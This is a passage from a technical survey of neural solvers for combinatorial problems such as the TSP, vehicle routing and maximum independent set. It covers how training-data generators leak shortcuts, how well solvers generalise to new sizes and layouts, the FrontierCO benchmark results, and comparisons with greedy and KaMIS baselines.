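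Accuracy was lower on the full set of 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions. Always answering "no" would score above 90% on that set, so a high score would mean little. Accuracy was lower still on 250,000 pairs labelled by a solver, with ten conditions in $p$ and eight in $q$, although "yes" and "no" were as evenly balanced as in training.

The researchers concluded that the networks had exploited some property of the generation method, but didn't identify it. When $q$ contains $p$, the permitted rewrites make $p$ stricter, for instance by adding a condition, or make $q$ looser by deleting one. When $q$ doesn't contain $p$, they make $p$ looser or $q$ stricter. After dozens of rewrites, the relative lengths of the two queries and the number of distinct variables in each are likely to correlate with the label, so the networks may have used these features.

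Both of the harder tests also changed the mix of query sizes, so augmentation may not account for all of the fall in accuracy. The paper reports no test on unaugmented pairs with the same mix of sizes as the training data, which would have separated the two effects. Still, the 94.2% accuracy on matching data was a poor guide to accuracy on the harder tests.

### Complete samplers can leak the answer too

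A model can still learn shortcuts when its training sampler can produce every instance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used logic puzzles that give some facts and some if-then rules and ask whether a certain statement follows. A simple algorithm solves these in polynomial time, so labelling them takes little computation and the sampler theorem doesn't apply. The researchers wrote two generators, each able to produce every puzzle in the set. One drew facts and rules at random and then computed the answer. The other first assigned true or false to each statement and then generated rules to match.

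Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, separately on each of two kinds of puzzle. After training on the first kind, it scored at least 95.5% on new puzzles of that kind at every depth of reasoning, but 57.3% on puzzles of the second kind that needed six steps. After training on the second kind, it scored at least 99.0% on that kind and as little as 53.0% on the first. They also constructed weights by hand with which BERT solves every puzzle in the set, which shows that the network was large enough for the task.

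One shortcut was to count the rules, because more rules make more statements provable and the answer "yes" more likely. The researchers could balance the data to remove this clue, but there are countless others. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) balanced the same kind of data more thoroughly and weakened many such correlations, but warns that a network may still exploit subtler ones.

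For SAT, a careful generator can block the crudest shortcuts. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) describes the generator built for NeuroSAT, a network that predicts satisfiability. It adds random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then reverses one negation in the last clause, which makes the formula satisfiable again. The two formulas differ only in that negation, so a network can't tell them apart by counting clauses or variables. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) still used 25,000 such pairs for this reason. But the method has to check satisfiability after each new clause, which is computation that planting avoids.

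### Do the missing cases matter in practice?

Leaving instances out of the training data does no harm if they never arise in practice. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, prove that efficient generators can produce almost no inputs from some large sets, with or without labels, beyond a few stored in advance. They conclude that if real-world inputs also come from efficient processes, a learner can ignore such sets, and some tasks that would otherwise need exponentially many examples need only polynomially many.

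This argument doesn't cover everything that a labelled sampler misses, because instances can arise in practice without anyone knowing their answers. Anyone can write down a random formula with 500 variables in an instant, even if labelling it takes a day. Circuit designers also produce formulas without knowing in advance whether they are satisfiable. In the circuit data behind *HardCore Generation*, over 99% of the formulas are unsatisfiable, and efficient SAT samplers must miss some unsatisfiable formulas. Exact solvers can solve the formulas in this dataset, so the proofs are of manageable length, but a generator that relies on planting small contradictions would not produce formulas like these.

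### Training without exact labels

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions with exactly correct labels, but many neural solvers don't learn from such data. Reinforcement learning needs no solved instances, so Kool and colleagues' generator could output any map. Yehuda and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply to reinforcement learning methods.

Some maps, such as one with customers in two distant towns, can appear in training but may be so rare that they never do. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) found realistic distributions on which current neural solvers consistently do badly, and names uniform training data as a primary cause. A better generator could reduce this failure, which doesn't come from any limit in complexity theory. Reinforcement learning helps with only one of the two possible answers when the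 question is whether a formula can be satisfied. A program can reward a network for satisfying more clauses, but for an arbitrary formula it has no quick way to check whether the answer "unsatisfiable" is correct.

The theorem also doesn't apply to supervised training on approximate solutions, because a heuristic can supply a good tour for any map without anyone having to prove that it is the shortest. The sampler argument applies only if the labels carry a guarantee that is itself NP-hard to achieve. An example would be a guarantee that every label is within 10% of the optimum, for a problem where getting that close is NP-hard. The coin flips would then again serve as proof of the label, so an efficient generator would again have to leave out some instances. Labels from heuristics usually carry no such guarantee.

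Even when the generator leaves nothing out, the choice of solutions used as training labels can make a problem harder to learn than it needs to be. *Learning Hard Optimization Problems* (Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2021) studies this effect in factory scheduling. When a machine was slowed down little by little, the schedules from the solver that supplied the labels changed abruptly. Many different schedules can be optimal, and a solver that uses randomness or runs out of time may return very different ones for nearly identical instances. A network of fixed size approximates such abrupt changes poorly. The networks became markedly more accurate when the solution chosen for each instance resembled those of neighbouring instances.

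For a network inside an exact solver, the labels can come from the solver's own search. *Deep Symbolic Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) trained rules for choosing which part of a branch-and-bound search to explore next. On each of three problems, 1,000 small generated instances yielded between about 64,000 and 86,000 training examples, because one run of the solver involves many choices. The solver may take exponential time to produce them, so it is not an efficient sampler under the theorem's definition, but the running time is manageable on small instances. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, caution that a sparse enough set of solver-labelled instances can have the same defects as an efficiently generated one. If a rule only orders an exact search, though, a hard case missing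 from the training data can slow the solver but does not make its answer wrong.

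## What happens when instances change in size, layout or structure

The instances a solver is used on can differ from its training instances in size, layout or structure. For example, a delivery firm may gain customers, serve customers in a few towns instead of all over the map, or buy larger vans or promise deliveries at certain hours. Real instances often differ in several of these ways at once, so a poor result doesn't show which difference caused it.

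*Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* shows how size can mask the effect of layout. It tested a network trained on nearly uniform maps of 50 cities on TSPLIB maps of up to 1,400 cities. The gap correlated strongly with the number of cities (0.907). The paper then held size fixed with a new test set, TSPLib50, whose 10,000 instances each consist of 50 cities drawn at random from one TSPLIB map. The average gap on this set was only 1.8%. In the four instances with the largest gaps, wide empty spaces separated the clusters of cities, and the network's tours often crossed themselves, which an optimal tour in the plane never does.

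### More cities

In an attention layer, each city's new list of numbers is a weighted average of information from all the cities. The layer computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant city $j$ is to city $i$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Every extra city adds a term to the sum in the softmax denominator. Suppose ten useful neighbours each score 3 points higher than the other cities, which gives each neighbour about 20 times the weight of any other city. On a map of 100 cities, the ten neighbours receive 69% of the total weight. With the same scores, they receive 17% on a map of 1,000 cities and 2% on a map of 10,000, and the rest goes to cities that hardly matter for the next step of the tour.

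Adding cities to a square of fixed size brings them closer together. On a uniform map, the average distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.05 for 100 cities and 0.005 for 10,000. A network trained on 100 cities has had little training in distinguishing distances that small. As Thyssens and colleagues point out, a larger uniform map therefore comes from a different distribution, even though the rule for placing each city is the same.

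Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, measured how map size affects attention. They trained two networks on maps of 100 cities and recorded how much weight each gave to cities at different distances. On new maps of 100 cities, both gave more weight to nearby cities. On maps of 1,000, an ordinary transformer (a network built from attention layers) no longer did. The other network still did, because each of its layers also received information about every city's nearest neighbours.

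### Different layouts

Solvers generally rescale a map to fit the unit square. Suppose 99 customers live in a city 10 km across and one lives 200 km away. After rescaling, the city is about 0.05 wide, which is the typical distance between neighbours on a map of 100 uniformly distributed customers. Nearly all the decisions that affect the route then depend on differences much smaller than those in the training data.

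Layout also affects normalisation, the rescaling of a network's internal numbers between layers. For each feature, instance normalisation subtracts the average over the cities on the map and divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the numbers in a familiar range, but it discards their average level, which could help distinguish one kind of map from another. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention this problem in *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts*. Batch normalisation usually relies on averages stored during training, which may be wrong for a new layout. Layer normalisation rescales each city's numbers without reference to the other cities.

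*MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the layout while keeping every instance at 100 customers. One solver it tested was the released version of POMO, which was trained only on uniform maps. POMO, a widely used successor to the solver of Kool and colleagues, tries every city as a starting point and keeps the best solution. Its average TSP gap was 0.88% on new uniform maps, 2.99% on maps with the cities in stripes and 3.89% on clustered maps. In vehicle routing, its gap was −0.93% on uniform maps and 8.30% on striped ones. The negative gap means POMO beat the reference solutions, which came from a short run of LKH-3 and were not optimal.

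### Different structure

A change in vehicle capacity can affect a routing network's performance as much as a change in customer locations. These networks usually receive each customer's demand divided by the vehicle's capacity, so their inputs change with the capacity even when the customers stay the same. If demands range from 1 to 9, as in the tests of Yi and colleagues, a capacity of 20 gives inputs between 0.05 and 0.45, while a capacity of 250 gives inputs between 0.004 and 0.036, and the two ranges do not overlap. When the capacity changed, POMO's average gap was 8.34%.

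Some changes remove an instance's geometric layout. Feng and colleagues studied this with the Steiner tree problem, which is to connect a given set of nodes in a graph with the lowest total edge weight, passing through other nodes where that helps. They trained one network on graphs drawn in the plane and another on graphs without such a layout, each to predict which extra nodes to include. The first network's accuracy rose quickly, but the second's did not improve. This is worse than a failure to generalise, because the second network was trained on the type of graph it failed on. More training data of that type may therefore not help a network of this design.

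RRNCO, a neural solver designed for realistic asymmetric costs, was tested on asymmetric TSP instances from applications such as crane operations and robot motion. It had a gap of 1.42% on instances with 131 cities and 15.46% on a harder set with 323 to 932 cities. LKH-3 had gaps of 0.00% and 0.08% on the same two sets. Both the size and the application changed between the sets, so either could explain the rise in RRNCO's gap.

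### Early comparisons

Joshi, Cappart, Rousseau and Laurent found in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2022) that solvers trained on small instances lose accuracy on larger ones, as Davidovitch and colleagues recount. Training a network on large instances from the start required far more examples. A network first trained on small instances improved when its training continued at the larger size.

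Liu and colleagues compared three neural solvers with three traditional ones on five kinds of TSP map, with between 50 and 10,000 cities. The traditional solvers found better tours at every size and on every kind of map. The neural solvers did especially badly on large maps and on clustered ones. However, on small random maps they needed at most a tenth of the time and energy that the traditional solvers took to find tours of the same quality.

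In this comparison, Liu and colleagues also tuned the traditional solvers' parameters on the same training instances that the networks used, a control that most other comparisons lack. When the training instances didn't represent the test instances, the tuned solvers got worse too, but the neural solvers got much worse. Any method that adapts to data can therefore get worse when the data shifts. A tuned heuristic probably suffers less because tuning adjusts only a few numbers, while most of its behaviour is fixed in its code.

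### FrontierCO

FrontierCO, the benchmark of Feng and colleagues, extends the comparison to eight problems. Besides the TSP, vehicle routing, independent set and Steiner trees, it includes:

- dominating set: choose the fewest nodes such that every other node has a chosen neighbour;
- facility location: decide which depots to open and which customers each should serve;
- p-median: the same with a fixed number of depots;
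- job-shop scheduling: assign the steps of many jobs to machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible.

Each problem has an easy set, which was once challenging but is now handled well by the best traditional solvers, and a hard set, which is still open or very slow to solve. The hard instances are not always larger, since the hard independent set graphs have at most 4,000 nodes and the easy ones have up to eight million. For the TSP, the easy set consists of 29 TSPLIB maps with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and the hard set consists of 19 synthetic maps with 10,000 to ten million. The easy set therefore tests the TSP networks on unfamiliar layouts, and the hard set tests them mainly on unfamiliar sizes.

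Feng and colleagues count 16 learned solvers, while their lists name 14 neural solvers from earlier papers, two simple networks for Steiner trees and three language-model agents. The neural solvers were trained on synthetic instances, in most cases before the benchmark existed. Each solver had one hour per instance on a single CPU core, and the neural solvers also had a GPU. The table gives average primal gaps on the hard sets for the best neural solver and the best agent on each problem. This selection favours the learned solvers, since a user would not know in advance which to pick.

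| Problem (hard set) | Traditional solver | Best neural solver | Best language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Dominating set | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| TSP | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Facility location | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| p-median | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
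| Steiner tree | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

No neural solver beat the traditional one on any hard set. The two entries of 100% mean that no neural solver produced a usable solution to any instance. The networks ran out of memory on dominating set and on three other problems.

The neural solvers did best on job-shop scheduling. L-RHO, which uses a network to help schedule work one stretch of time at a time, came within 1.03% of the reference in about a minute, while the exact solver CPLEX used the whole hour. In facility location, networks chose where a branch-and-bound solver should split. Three networks had gaps of 3.2% to 3.5% on the easy set, and all three had a gap of 55.35% on the hard set. The most likely explanation is that the solver was still on its first steps when the hour ran out, so the networks' choices made no difference.

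### What LEHD's 77% consists of

In the benchmark's most striking result, Feng and colleagues compare LEHD's gap of 0.72% on a standard TSP benchmark with gaps of 10% on their easy set and 77% on their hard set. The first figure is an optimality gap and the other two are primal gaps, but the two measures differ little on the easy set, where a primal gap of 10.23% corresponds to an optimality gap of about 11.4%. LEHD's tours were therefore much worse on real maps of 1,000 or more cities. Feng and colleagues don't give the instance size or search time for the 0.72% result, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from layout.

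The 77% is mostly a count of missing tours. The benchmark gives no results for single instances, but the mean and standard deviation, 76.84% and 34.23%, allow an estimate. If a share $p$ of the runs failed and scored 100%, and the others all had the same gap $g$, then

$$(1-p)(100-g) = 23.16, \qquad \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(100-g) = 34.23$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.69$ and $g \approx 26$, so about 13 of the 19 runs produced no tour. The other six produced tours a little over a third longer than the reference tours. Failed runs account for about 68 of the 77 percentage points, and poor tours for about eight.

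For the diffusion solver DIFUSCO, which averaged 69%, the same calculation also gives 13 failures, but a gap of only about 2% on the other six maps. DIFUSCO's network had trained on maps of 10,000 cities. The two solvers have similar averages, but only DIFUSCO produced good tours whenever it finished.

A separate speed test makes so many timeouts plausible. LEHD runs its network again for every city it adds, and its fastest setting took 6 seconds for 1,002 cities and 4,767 seconds, more than an hour, for 18,512. Two details in the benchmark still count against the estimate. LEHD's reported running times on the hard set vary too little for 13 runs to have used the full hour. The benchmark also lists the same standard deviation, 34.23%, for LEHD and another solver, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

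The other solver, SIL, produced a tour for every map, even the one with ten million cities, with an average gap of 21%. Its design keeps computation proportional to the number of cities. Neural solvers therefore don't have to scale poorly, but SIL's tours were still far worse than those of LKH-3, which had an average gap of 2.89%. In the speed test, LKH-3 took at most five seconds on any map, and its gap from the reference never exceeded 2.25%. SIL took about half a minute or more, and its gap ranged from 0.82% to 11.33%. The largest gap was on a map of 13,509 US cities, although four of the other maps had about as many cities or more.

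### The language-model agents

Each agent in FrontierCO used a language model to write a solver program and then revise it over 64 rounds, using scores on small validation instances to improve it. The best program then had an hour to solve each test instance. Among these agents, Self-Refine revises its best program so far, FunSearch evolves several groups of programs in parallel, and ReEvo adds written reflections on earlier attempts.

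Only the agents beat traditional solvers on any of the eight problems. On the easy independent set graphs, Self-Refine had a gap of 1.30% and ReEvo 1.44%, against 1.51% for the heuristic KaMIS. On hard vehicle routing, FunSearch had a gap of 6.52%, against 6.74% for HGS (hybrid genetic search), a leading heuristic, but the other two agents did worse than HGS. All three winning margins are small compared with the variation between instances. FunSearch also matched LKH-3 on the easier asymmetric TSP instances, with a gap of 0.00%.

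The programs combined known techniques. FunSearch's vehicle routing program repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it. Self-Refine's independent set program shrinks the graph, then solves what remains exactly if it is small and uses heuristic search if it is large. Feng and colleagues could trace every program's ideas to existing algorithms.

Programs of this kind can generalise better than networks to instances of a different size. The agents' validation instances for facility location had 100 depots and 100 customers. FunSearch's program had a gap of 7.31% with 1,000 of each and 7.41% with 2,000, while the best network's gap rose from 3.22% to 55.35%. But an agent can also produce a bad final program. On hard dominating set, FunSearch had a gap of 95%, compared with 5.7% for Self-Refine. On hard vehicle routing, Self-Refine's gap was 27.5%. Averaged over all eight problems and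 both sets, the agents' gaps were between 13% and 20%. Self-Refine used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the programs current models would write.

### Training on several kinds of map

The simplest remedy for an unfamiliar layout is to train on more layouts. Let $g_w(s)$ be the gap on instance $s$ of a solver with network weights $w$, and let $D_1, \dots, D_K$ be $K$ kinds of map. Mixed training minimises a weighted average over the kinds, and worst-group training minimises the average gap on whichever kind is currently worst:

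$$\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_k}[g_w(s)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_w \max_{k}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_k}[g_w(s)]$$

Jiang and colleagues introduced a form of worst-group training for routing in 2022. It protects only against the kinds of map included in training, and because it averages within each kind, the solver can still do badly on rare instances.

Miao and colleagues compromise by training on uniform, clustered and half-clustered maps, and drawing more instances from the kinds on which the gap and the training loss are currently large. They also replace parts of POMO's network with a mixture of experts. A selector activates three of eight small subnetworks for each input, and a ninth is always active. The selector tended to choose different subnetworks for uniform and clustered maps of 100 customers.

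The new network was tested on instances with 100 to 200 nodes, 20 from TSPLIB and 20 from CVRPLIB, the vehicle routing counterpart of TSPLIB. Its average gap was 0.61% on TSPLIB, compared with POMO's 2.38%, and 3.80% on CVRPLIB, compared with POMO's 5.55%. On one map, d198, POMO's tour was 20% too long and the new network's was 3% too long.

Most of this gain probably comes from the training maps rather than the experts. AMDKD, an earlier method without experts, trains a single network to imitate several others that each specialise in one kind of map. Its gaps on the same instances were 0.96% and 3.93%, so it achieved most of the new solver's improvement over POMO. In the new solver's paper, tests that removed one component at a time also showed that mixed training contributed the most, while redesigning the experts reduced the average gap only from 1.19% to 1.16%.

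AMDKD's breadth made it less accurate on uniform maps. With 100 cities, its gap on these maps was 0.39%, compared with 0.19% for POMO, while on clustered maps its gap was 0.32%, compared with 2.16% for POMO. The mixture of experts avoided this loss, with gaps of 0.17% on uniform maps and 0.31% on clustered ones, but it took nearly twice as long to run.

### Generating maps that expose weak spots

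Mixed training requires someone to choose the kinds of map. A hardness-adaptive curriculum instead shifts the cities in each training map slightly in the direction that most increases the solver's gap. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* found that these shifts were too small to turn a uniform map into a clustered one. The median change in a coordinate was about 0.023 in a unit square.

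The paper's own method, COGS, gets more varied maps by training a generative model on a mix of clustered and uniform maps, so that the model can also produce intermediate ones. It then applies the same shift to the model's output. On TSPLib50, the average gap was almost the same with COGS (1.83%) as with the curriculum alone (1.82%), but the gap on the worst 0.5% of instances was 9.9% with COGS, compared with 13.4% with the curriculum and 33.2% after uniform training. On artificial maps with tight clusters, the gap on the worst 1% fell from 220% to 70%, which is still very poor.

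Much of the gain again came from simply including clustered maps. Training directly on the hand-designed mix, without the generative model, gave a gap of 11.1% on the worst 0.5%. All these tests were on the TSP with 50 cities.

### Changing the normalisation

Yi and colleagues still trained on uniformly distributed cities but changed the network. Their solver, MixRoute, computes instance, layer and batch normalisation in parallel, and a small learned component sets how much of each to use for each city. The rest of the solver is essentially POMO.

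The TSP gap, averaged over uniform maps and nine other layouts, fell from 1.70% to 0.87%. In vehicle routing, where the average also covers changed demands and capacities, the gap fell from 2.83% to 0.72%. The improvement was largest on maps with customers in a ring, where the gap fell from 7.11% to −0.87%. On striped maps it fell from 8.30% to 1.13%, and when the capacity changed, it fell from 8.34% to 3.36%.

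So part of the problem that had seemed to come from a lack of varied training data came from a weakness in the network's design. Varied data is still useful with the new design, though. On clustered TSP maps, MixRoute had a gap of 2.12%, while AMDKD, which had trained on clustered maps, had a gap of 1.12%. MixRoute also did worse than POMO when customers' delivery windows were wider or narrower than in training, with a gap of 12.55% compared with POMO's 7.73%.

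Yi and colleagues ran all these controlled tests with 100 customers. On CVRPLIB, where sizes range from 15 to 1,000 and layouts and demands also vary, the gap fell from 11.80% to 7.94%, which is still about ten times the average on the controlled tests.

### Continuing the training at a larger size

Davidovitch and colleagues address size in the way the results of Joshi and colleagues suggest. They first train their diffusion solver, ResizeCO, on small maps with known good solutions, then continue training it on maps of the target size with no solutions given. For each of these maps, the solver samples a group of tours, and the update makes tours shorter than the group's average more likely. A fast local search improves the final tour.

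ResizeCO had a gap of 0.33% when going from 100 cities to 500. The gap rose to 2.71% without training at the larger size, 2.29% without training on small maps, and 0.52% without neighbour information in the attention layers. Training at the larger size therefore matters most, so someone has to know the new size in advance and train the method for it.

In the largest test, solvers trained on 1,000-city maps were run on 10,000-city maps. ResizeCO had a gap of 2.05%, and MaskCO, the diffusion solver it builds on, had a gap of 5.26%. GenSCO, another diffusion solver, had a gap of 0.25% when going from 500 cities to 1,000 but 25% when going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a solver that handles a modest increase in size may still do badly on a larger one. LKH-3 had a gap of 0.09% on the same 10,000-city maps, but it took 5.6 minutes for the whole test set, compared with 34 seconds for ResizeCO.

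ResizeCO was trained only on uniform maps. In vehicle routing with 10,000 customers, its routes were 0.1% shorter than the reference routes on uniform maps but 8.64% longer on CVRPLIB instances of similar size. On large TSPLIB maps, its gap was 5.40%. Even when a solver handles the change in size, a change in layout causes a large loss in solution quality.

The next table shows which changes each remedy was tested on. None of the four tests covers a change from straight-line distances to distances that depend on the direction of travel, as on one-way routes.

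| Remedy | Size | Layout | Demands, capacity or time windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training with experts (Miao and colleagues) | From 100 to at most 200 nodes | Yes | Only as they vary in CVRPLIB |
| Generated maps (*Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*) | No, 50 cities throughout | Yes | No |
| Mixed normalisation (Yi and colleagues) | Only in CVRPLIB, up to 1,000 nodes | Yes | Yes |
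| Training at the target size (Davidovitch and colleagues) | Yes, up to about 15,000 nodes | Only in TSPLIB and CVRPLIB | Only as they vary in CVRPLIB |

### Specialising instead

All these remedies are meant to make one solver work on many kinds of instance, whereas Thyssens and colleagues want a solver to fit one realistic distribution well. AMDKD's drop in performance on uniform maps is an example of the trade-off they expect in a network of fixed size, although a more flexible network, such as the mixture of experts, can sometimes avoid it.

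The experiments used fixed maps of 200, 500 or 10,000 customers, and each instance consisted of 100 customers drawn at random from a map. They compared four neural solvers trained on such instances with LKH-3 and HGS under equal time limits of 0.7, 5 and 50 seconds.

On one clustered vehicle routing map, the best network beat HGS by 4.2% with 50 seconds per instance. This result needs checking because LKH-3, a separately developed heuristic, came within 0.6% of HGS on the same instances at every time limit. Either both heuristics missed solutions about 4% better on problems with only 100 customers, or something in the comparison is wrong. On the other six vehicle routing test sets, no network beat HGS at any time limit. On the TSP, the best network roughly tied with LKH-3, with gaps of about 0.1% on several maps.

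These comparisons don't show whether training on the fixed map itself helped, but Thyssens and colleagues also trained three of the solvers on newly generated maps of the same general kind and tested both versions on instances from the fixed map. The version trained on the fixed map did better in only 13 of the 24 comparisons. On the clustered TSP map, the solver NeuOpt had a gap of 2.36% after training on that map and 0.32% after training on many different clustered maps. So a firm with regular customers has good reason to train on maps that resemble its own, but it should check whether training on its own map alone gives shorter routes.

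## What strong baselines show: the case of maximum independent set

A learned solver can do badly even on its own training distribution without anyone noticing. Nobody knows the size of the largest independent set in a typical random graph with 3,000 nodes, so researchers judge a solver by comparing it with other solvers. If those are weak, a poor result looks good. For maximum independent set, two useful baselines are KaMIS, a specialised heuristic, and a greedy rule that takes a few lines of code.

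### Minimum-degree greedy

A node's degree is its number of neighbours. Minimum-degree greedy adds a node of lowest degree to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours, and repeats until nothing is left. Take six nodes with the edges A–B, B–C, B–D, C–D, D–E and E–F:

1. A and F have the lowest degree, 1. Greedy breaks the tie by picking A, and deletes B.
2. C and F now have degree 1. Greedy picks C and deletes D.
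3. Only E and F remain. Greedy picks E and deletes F.

The result {A, C, E} is optimal. A–B, C–D and E–F are all edges, so an independent set can contain at most one node from each pair. Starting with B would have deleted A, C and D and led to a set of two.

*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), which uses this rule to choose test questions for language models, states its guarantee:

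$$|S| \ge \sum_{v} \frac{1}{\deg(v)+1}$$

For the six nodes, the sum is 2.17, so greedy must find at least three. The guarantee is much weaker on denser graphs. If 3,000 nodes each have degree 100, greedy is guaranteed to find only 30.

Greedy can also fail badly. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes with no edges between them, each connected to every member of a group of 100 nodes that are all connected to one another. One more node is connected only to the first 100. This node has the lowest degree, so greedy picks it and deletes the first 100. It can then add only one node from the group, which gives a set of two instead of 100.

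### KaMIS

Lamm, Sanders and colleagues (2015), in *Finding Near-Optimal Independent Sets at Scale*, describe ReduMIS, the stronger of KaMIS's two main versions. It works in a loop:

1. Shrink the graph with rules that provably preserve an optimal solution. For example, a node with only one neighbour can always join the set, because swapping the neighbour for it never makes the set smaller. (All three of greedy's picks above were of this kind.) If a node has two neighbours that are not connected to each other, some optimal set contains either that node or both neighbours, so the program merges the three and decides later.
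2. Search the remaining graph. The program keeps a population of independent sets and combines two of them by taking one region of the graph from each. Local search then removes a node wherever two others can replace it.
3. Commit to the tenth of the best set's nodes that have the lowest degree, delete their neighbours, and return to step 1, since the smaller graph often allows new reductions.

Step 3 is a guess, so ReduMIS is a heuristic. Step 1 alone cut a European road network from 18 million nodes to 11,879. On every test graph that an exact solver could finish within ten hours, all five runs of ReduMIS found an optimal set. It did worse on large meshes, where the reductions achieve little. On one mesh, plain local search found sets averaging 480,942 nodes, compared with 480,072 for ReduMIS. *Accelerating Local Search for the Maximum Independent Set Problem* (2016) introduced the other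 version, OnlineMIS, because ReduMIS is slow on huge networks.

### The dispute over physics-inspired networks

In *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021), three researchers at Amazon trained a network separately on each graph they wanted to solve. Training and test instances were therefore identical. The network assigns each node $i$ a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises an expression that resembles the energy of a physical system:

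$$-\sum_i x_i + P \sum_{(i,j) \in E} x_i x_j$$

The first sum rewards choosing nodes, and the second penalises choosing both ends of an edge. After rounding, a clean-up step removes one node from any chosen pair still joined by an edge.

The paper concluded that the network "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and scales to millions of variables. But for independent set, the researchers compared it with only one other algorithm, Boppana–Halldórsson, on graphs of up to a few hundred nodes. For larger graphs, they compared their results with theoretical upper bounds.

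Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran minimum-degree greedy on the same kind of graph, random graphs whose nodes all have three neighbours or all have five. With five neighbours, greedy found sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, greedy running on a laptop was more than 10,000 times faster. They proposed greedy as a "minimal benchmark" that any new method should beat before others take it seriously. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer and fewer bad ones, did better than greedy. With three neighbours per node, it reached 98.4% of the upper bound, and the optimum is probably at about 99.0%.

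Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), the Amazon researchers, replied with a better network and a larger penalty $P$. On graphs with three neighbours per node, the new network matched greedy at about 94.7% of the bound, but with five neighbours a small gap remained. They also found that their clean-up code had been needlessly slow, which accounted for part of the 10,000-fold difference in speed. They objected that greedy inevitably does well on sparse graphs and that random regular graphs lack the highly connected hubs of real networks.

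The objection is a fair warning against using greedy as the only baseline. But the original claim was based on these same regular graphs, where even the improved network at best tied with greedy and stayed well below simulated annealing.

Lelarge offers a partial explanation in *Graph Neural Networks and Maximum Independent Sets*. In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. If all nodes start with the same numbers and each has four neighbours, their numbers stay identical after every update. The network then can't distinguish a large grid, where half the nodes can form an independent set, from a random graph where at most 41.12% can. The Amazon researchers avoided this by starting from random numbers, but Lelarge considers it unclear whether even a network that does so can imitate minimum-degree greedy.

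### Replacing the network with random numbers

A learned solver can also match a strong baseline because it includes parts of one. In *Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search*, Li, Chen and Koltun (2018) trained a network to estimate how likely each node is to belong to an optimal set. Their program uses these estimates to extend many partial solutions, and it also uses reductions and local search from KaMIS.

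In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (2022), Böther, Kißig and colleagues rewrote the program and replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. On 500 graphs derived from logical formulas, the average set had 426.25 nodes with the network and 426.48 with random numbers. On random graphs with 700 to 800 nodes, the averages were 43.90 and 44.02. The random version also managed its list of partial solutions slightly differently, but Böther and colleagues found the same pattern across many configurations. Without the routines from KaMIS, the original program failed to complete a solution for any of the 500 formula graphs within 30 seconds, although its network had been trained on such graphs.

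The same test gave the opposite result for LwD, a solver trained by reinforcement learning that adds several nodes per step. Its sets became noticeably smaller when random numbers replaced its network's output, so the network was contributing to the results. On one benchmark collection, LwD took 4 seconds on average to find its solutions, compared with 121 seconds for KaMIS.

Learning can also speed up an exact solver. Langedal, Hespe and Sanders (2024), in *Targeted Branching for the Maximum Independent Set Problem Using Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network to choose which node a branch-and-bound solver branches on next. This made the solver faster on 73% of the benchmark instances, with a median speedup of 24%.

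### A broad comparison on familiar graphs

In FrontierCO, learned solvers were tested on unfamiliar graphs. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2026) removed that difficulty by using training and test graphs of the same kind. For each combination of size and density, it used 4,000 generated graphs for training and, in the main tests, eight new ones. Each learned solver could train for up to 96 hours on one A100, a powerful GPU, or in one case on four. KaMIS ran on one CPU thread for up to 24 hours per graph, though ReduMIS usually finished within an hour on graphs of up to 3,000 nodes. Greedy and the learned solvers each had 20 attempts per graph, and the best one counted.

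The table gives average set sizes, so higher is better. LTFT is a learned solver that adds one node at a time. iSCO is a sampling method that runs on a GPU but involves no training.

| Graphs | KaMIS (ReduMIS) | Greedy | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | iSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 nodes, average degree 10 | 30.50 | 29.25 | 30.38 | 28.62 | 30.25 | 30.62 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, average degree 100 | 66.63 | 60.63 | 63.88 | 60.88 | 55.38 | 66.50 |
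| Random, 3,000 nodes, average degree 100 | 201.50 | 183.63 | 190.75 | 184.00 | 171.38 | 200.38 |
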